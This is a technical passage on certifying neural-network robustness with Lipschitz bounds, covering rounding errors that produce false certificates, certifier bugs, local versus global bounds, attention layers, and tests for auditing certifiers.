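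Euclidean certificates computed at several settings can together cover a transformation that has only one or two adjustable numbers. Changing the brightness by b moves a CIFAR image by at most 55.4b, so a certificate of radius 36/255 covers brightness changes of about 0.0025 in either direction. Forty evenly spaced versions of the image would therefore cover every brightness change from −0.1 to 0.1, provided they all have the same predicted class and at least that radius. The same approach works for rotations if one can bound how far the image moves per degree. It is impractical for a patch whose 75 values can vary independently, because ten settings for each value would require 10⁷⁵ checks.

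### The system around the network

A certified radius applies to the input of the certified function, which may not be the original image. Suppose a program divides all pixel values by 0.25 before the first layer. This multiplies distances by 4, so a radius of 0.42 at the network's input corresponds to 0.11 for the original image. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles distances, which halves the radius for the original image.

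Rounding values to 256 levels has no Lipschitz bound, because a tiny change can push a value across a rounding threshold. But if the clean image already uses those levels, rounding can at most double a perturbed image's distance from it. A change of half a level can become a whole level, and larger changes grow by a smaller factor. A certified radius of 0.14 after rounding therefore guarantees a radius of at least 0.07 before rounding.

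Some steps leave the system with no positive μ even though they preserve ν. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels, for example, never increases distances, but it gives the same result for many different images. If such a layer comes before a certified network or between two certified blocks, the whole system has no positive μ. A nonlinear final head with no known bound can place a class boundary arbitrarily close to any feature vector, so bounds on the features alone give no certified radius. Certifying the complete system requires a calculation that includes every step from the raw input to the final scores.

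The bounds also hold regardless of the training data. If an attacker adds training images with a small yellow square and the label "cat", the network may learn to call anything with the square a cat. The certificate then guarantees that this prediction is stable. Adding the square still cannot change an image's prediction if the change is smaller than the image's certified radius, but the patch in the example above changed the image by ten times the largest CIFAR-10 radius.

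Protecting against tampered training data requires a bound on how much the training result depends on each example. One way to get such a bound is to train many networks on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that altering one example changes at most one vote.

### Rounding errors in the certificate

The proofs of μ and ν assume exact real arithmetic, but most networks run in a floating-point format such as float32, which stores about seven significant digits. Rounding can violate both bounds. For example, a layer that adds 100 million to its input has μ = ν = 1 in exact arithmetic. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so in float32 the inputs 1 and 2 give the same output, and the inputs 3.999 and 4.001 give outputs 8 apart, which is 4,000 times the distance between the inputs.

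A program can also make numerical errors when it calculates the certificate. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the calculated certified radii of linear classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula, and of a network certified by a prominent verifier. Some of these examples only appeared to be within the radius because standard software miscalculated the length of the perturbation, but in others the perturbation was truly shorter than the certified radius. The paper proposes using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the exact value, so that the program can use the safe end of the range.

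Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found more serious mistakes in the published program for GloRo, the method that adds a "not certified" class. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel, so the network computed the same function as before. But the program calculated far too small a Lipschitz constant and reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Another bug made the program certify, at every radius, any input whose scores were all equal, although the correct radius for a tie is zero.

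They replaced the program with one whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The new program uses exact fractions and bounds spectral norms by Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, whereas power iteration approaches it from below. Each round of Gram iteration multiplies the transpose of the current matrix by the matrix itself, which squares the spectral norm. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never below its spectral norm. Computing this number for the final matrix and then taking its square root once for each round therefore gives an upper bound on the original norm, however many rounds are run. For the earlier matrix A, whose norm is 4, the bound is 4.03 at the start and 4.0002 after one round.

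With exact fractions, this calculation took tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 network. It took 19.5 seconds when Murray ran it in float64, a format with about 16 digits, while tracking the rounding error. He also proved that the result never falls below the true norm.

### Rounding errors in the network

A certifier that is correct for exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates when the network runs in floating point. Murray tested the formally verified certifier on three float32 image classifiers and found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

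An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. In one experiment, Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But adding and subtracting such large numbers increased the rounding errors about a millionfold. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network led to 370 refuted certificates, 7.9% of the total. Since the search can miss counterexamples, the true numbers may be higher.

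A larger Lipschitz bound cannot fix this, because the rounded network is not Lipschitz. Murray instead requires a larger margin. Let m be the margin that the program computes at x, L a Lipschitz bound for the exact margin, E₀ a bound on the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₁ a bound on that error anywhere within ε of x. The prediction is certified if, for every rival class,

m > Lε + E₀ + E₁.

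If m is the computed margin at x and E₀ bounds its rounding error, the exact margin is at least m − E₀. Moving the input by ε lowers the exact margin by at most Lε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz bound, and rounding at the new input lowers the computed margin by at most E₁. The computed margin therefore stays positive if m > E₀ + Lε + E₁. The method also checks that no number in the calculation overflows.

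The table shows certified robust accuracy in percent. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and measured how far its float32 values differed, which allowed smaller error bounds.

| Dataset | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Valid for float32 | Valid for float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
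| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because the rounding bound grows with the norm of the input, while Lε grows only with the radius. The norm is about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times on a set of handwritten characters, where a network with the same architecture lost little. In float16, which stores about three significant digits, the method certified nothing on any dataset.

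Murray's theory covers dense networks with activations such as ReLU that need no rounding. Its proof is machine-checked, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof. The theory does not cover μ, but the triangle inequality gives a similar result. If rounding moves every output by at most E, two inputs at distance D have computed outputs at least μD − 2E apart, so the network is guaranteed to separate them only if D > 2E/μ. With μ = 0.5 and E = 0.00001, this threshold is 0.00004. With the same E and μ = 0.00000625, the value certified for four spectrally normalised layers at c = 0.95, it is 3.2.

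Approximations during training can also leave the weights slightly outside their constraint. LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices with a truncated series, and Hu and colleagues correct the resulting error by projecting the matrices back at the end of each epoch. For the smallest updates, the truncated series stretches some vectors by up to two parts in ten million per step and never shrinks any. Even this small error can make a certificate overstate robustness, so a strict certificate should use the measured norms of the final weights.

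### Global and local bounds

A global bound has to cover the steepest part of the network, even if that part is far from any realistic input. On CIFAR-10, Murray certified 46.1% of the test predictions under exact arithmetic, and attacks changed at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor changed by the attacks, which suggests the global bound is loose.

A local bound only has to hold in a region around the input, but the certified radius cannot extend beyond that region. Suppose a prediction has a margin of 1. A global Lipschitz bound of 10 on the margin gives a certified radius of 0.1. If a local bound of 2 holds within distance 0.3 of the input, dividing the margin by the bound gives 0.5, but the certified radius is only 0.3. Enlarging the region to distance 0.4 might raise the local bound to 2.5, which would give a certified radius of 0.4.

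Local methods get tighter bounds mainly by finding neurons that cannot switch between active and inactive within the region. For example, if two inputs each stay between −0.1 and 0.1, then x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so a ReLU applied to it is always active. Hashemi and colleagues use such ranges in their local constraints. They also describe a mixed-integer method by Jordan and Dimakis that finds the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network but quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. DeepJ, a more recent program that Murray discusses, bounds local constants by tracking the ranges of both values and derivatives.

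A global bound takes one calculation per network, while a local bound takes one per input. Murray's comparison with DeepPoly gives an idea of the difference, although DeepPoly bounds each neuron between two linear functions over a region around the input rather than computing a Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly reached 41.3% certified robust accuracy under exact arithmetic, against 36.0% for the global bound. It took about 195 milliseconds per image on a GPU, compared with about 6 for Murray's basic float32 check on a laptop processor. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, DeepPoly reached only 49.4%, against 79.5% for the global bound, even though it had the easier task of covering only a box inside the Euclidean ball. The comparison favours the global method because training had kept these networks' global bounds small. On ordinary networks, global bounds may be too large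 to certify anything useful.

Proving a local bound on μ around each input also does not guarantee that the network separates inputs from different regions, as the example of |x| showed.

### Attention layers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use attention layers, which replace each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. In standard attention, the weights depend on inner products between items. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that attention of this kind has no global Lipschitz bound.

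When each item is a single number, the weight that item i gives to item j is proportional to e^(a xᵢxⱼ), for some constant a. If xᵢ = 0, all these weights are equal. Moving xᵢ slightly away from zero shifts weight towards items at one end of the range, which changes the weighted average faster when the items are more spread out. At xᵢ = 0, the slope of the output with respect to xᵢ is a times the variance of the items, plus 1/N for a sequence of N items. With a = 1, the slope is 6.3 for the sequence (0, 3, −3) and 600.3 for (0, 30, −30). Since the items can be arbitrarily far apart, no finite ν holds.

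Restricting the items to a bounded range gives a finite bound, but the bound depends on the range. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the inner products with negative squared distances and used the same learned matrix for both items in each pair. This version has a global Euclidean bound that grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. With the same weights, the bound is about 22 times larger for 1,024 items than for 16. Dividing the attention layer by its bound and multiplying by some c below 1 makes it a valid residual part for an i-ResNet, with μ = 1 − c. Kim and colleagues used such layers in a small language model that predicts text one character at a time.

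Layer normalisation, another standard component of transformers, has a similar problem because it divides each item by the spread of its own values, which can amplify differences without limit when that spread is close to zero. Brau and colleagues describe LipsFormer, which replaces both attention and layer normalisation with Lipschitz versions, but they consider such designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification. As of 2026, they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt reached billions of parameters by leaving out attention.

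Text also needs a different measure of distance, because replacing a word is a discrete change. Brau and colleagues cite work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds the Lipschitz constants of a text classifier's layers with respect to edit distance. With these bounds, one forward pass certifies that the prediction will stay the same under up to a certain number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

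### Auditing a claimed pair of bounds

An auditor can test claimed bounds by searching for two inputs x and x′ that make the ratio

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖/‖x − x′‖

as large as possible, and for another two that make it as small as possible. Any ratio above ν or below μ disproves that bound. A search guided by gradients is far more effective than random sampling. Luo and colleagues used one to find the steepest slopes of activation functions, as a check on the constants they had derived.

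Suppose a network has claimed bounds of 0.5 and 4, and the search finds ratios between 0.8 and 3.1. If the certificate is valid, the true μ lies between 0.5 and 0.8 and the true ν between 3.1 and 4, so the distortion ν/μ is between about 3.9 and 8. A wide gap between the certified and observed values can mean a loose certificate or a poor search. A valid certificate is nearly tight if the gap is narrow, but no search can prove that the certificate is valid.

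For the same reason, the search for a small ratio has to include distant pairs. One approach is to keep the two inputs at least a set distance apart while minimising the distance between their outputs. If the network has an inverse, the auditor can also choose two close outputs, run the network backwards on both, and adjust the outputs to push the recovered inputs apart. Running the recovered inputs forwards again guards against solver errors.

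Rounding can make very close pairs of inputs appear to violate a correct bound. Near 100, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.0000076 apart. If two inputs differ by 0.000001, rounding an output to the next number can add 7.6 to the ratio of output distance to input distance. An auditor can recalculate such pairs with more digits, as Murray did when he checked every counterexample in exact arithmetic. If the violation disappears, the mathematical bound may still be correct, but the program that runs the network does not satisfy it.

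The failures that Tobler and colleagues and Murray found also suggest direct tests of the certifying program:

- Halve the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and double the weights of the next. The function stays the same, so a sharp fall in the calculated ν points to a bug.
- Find an input with a tie for the highest score. Its certified radius must be zero.
- Add large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic. A certifier that accounts for rounding should withdraw most of its certificates. Murray's withdrew all of them at the standard radii.
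- Take certified test images and search within their radii for valid 8-bit images with a different prediction. Run this search on the complete system, including any resizing and normalisation.
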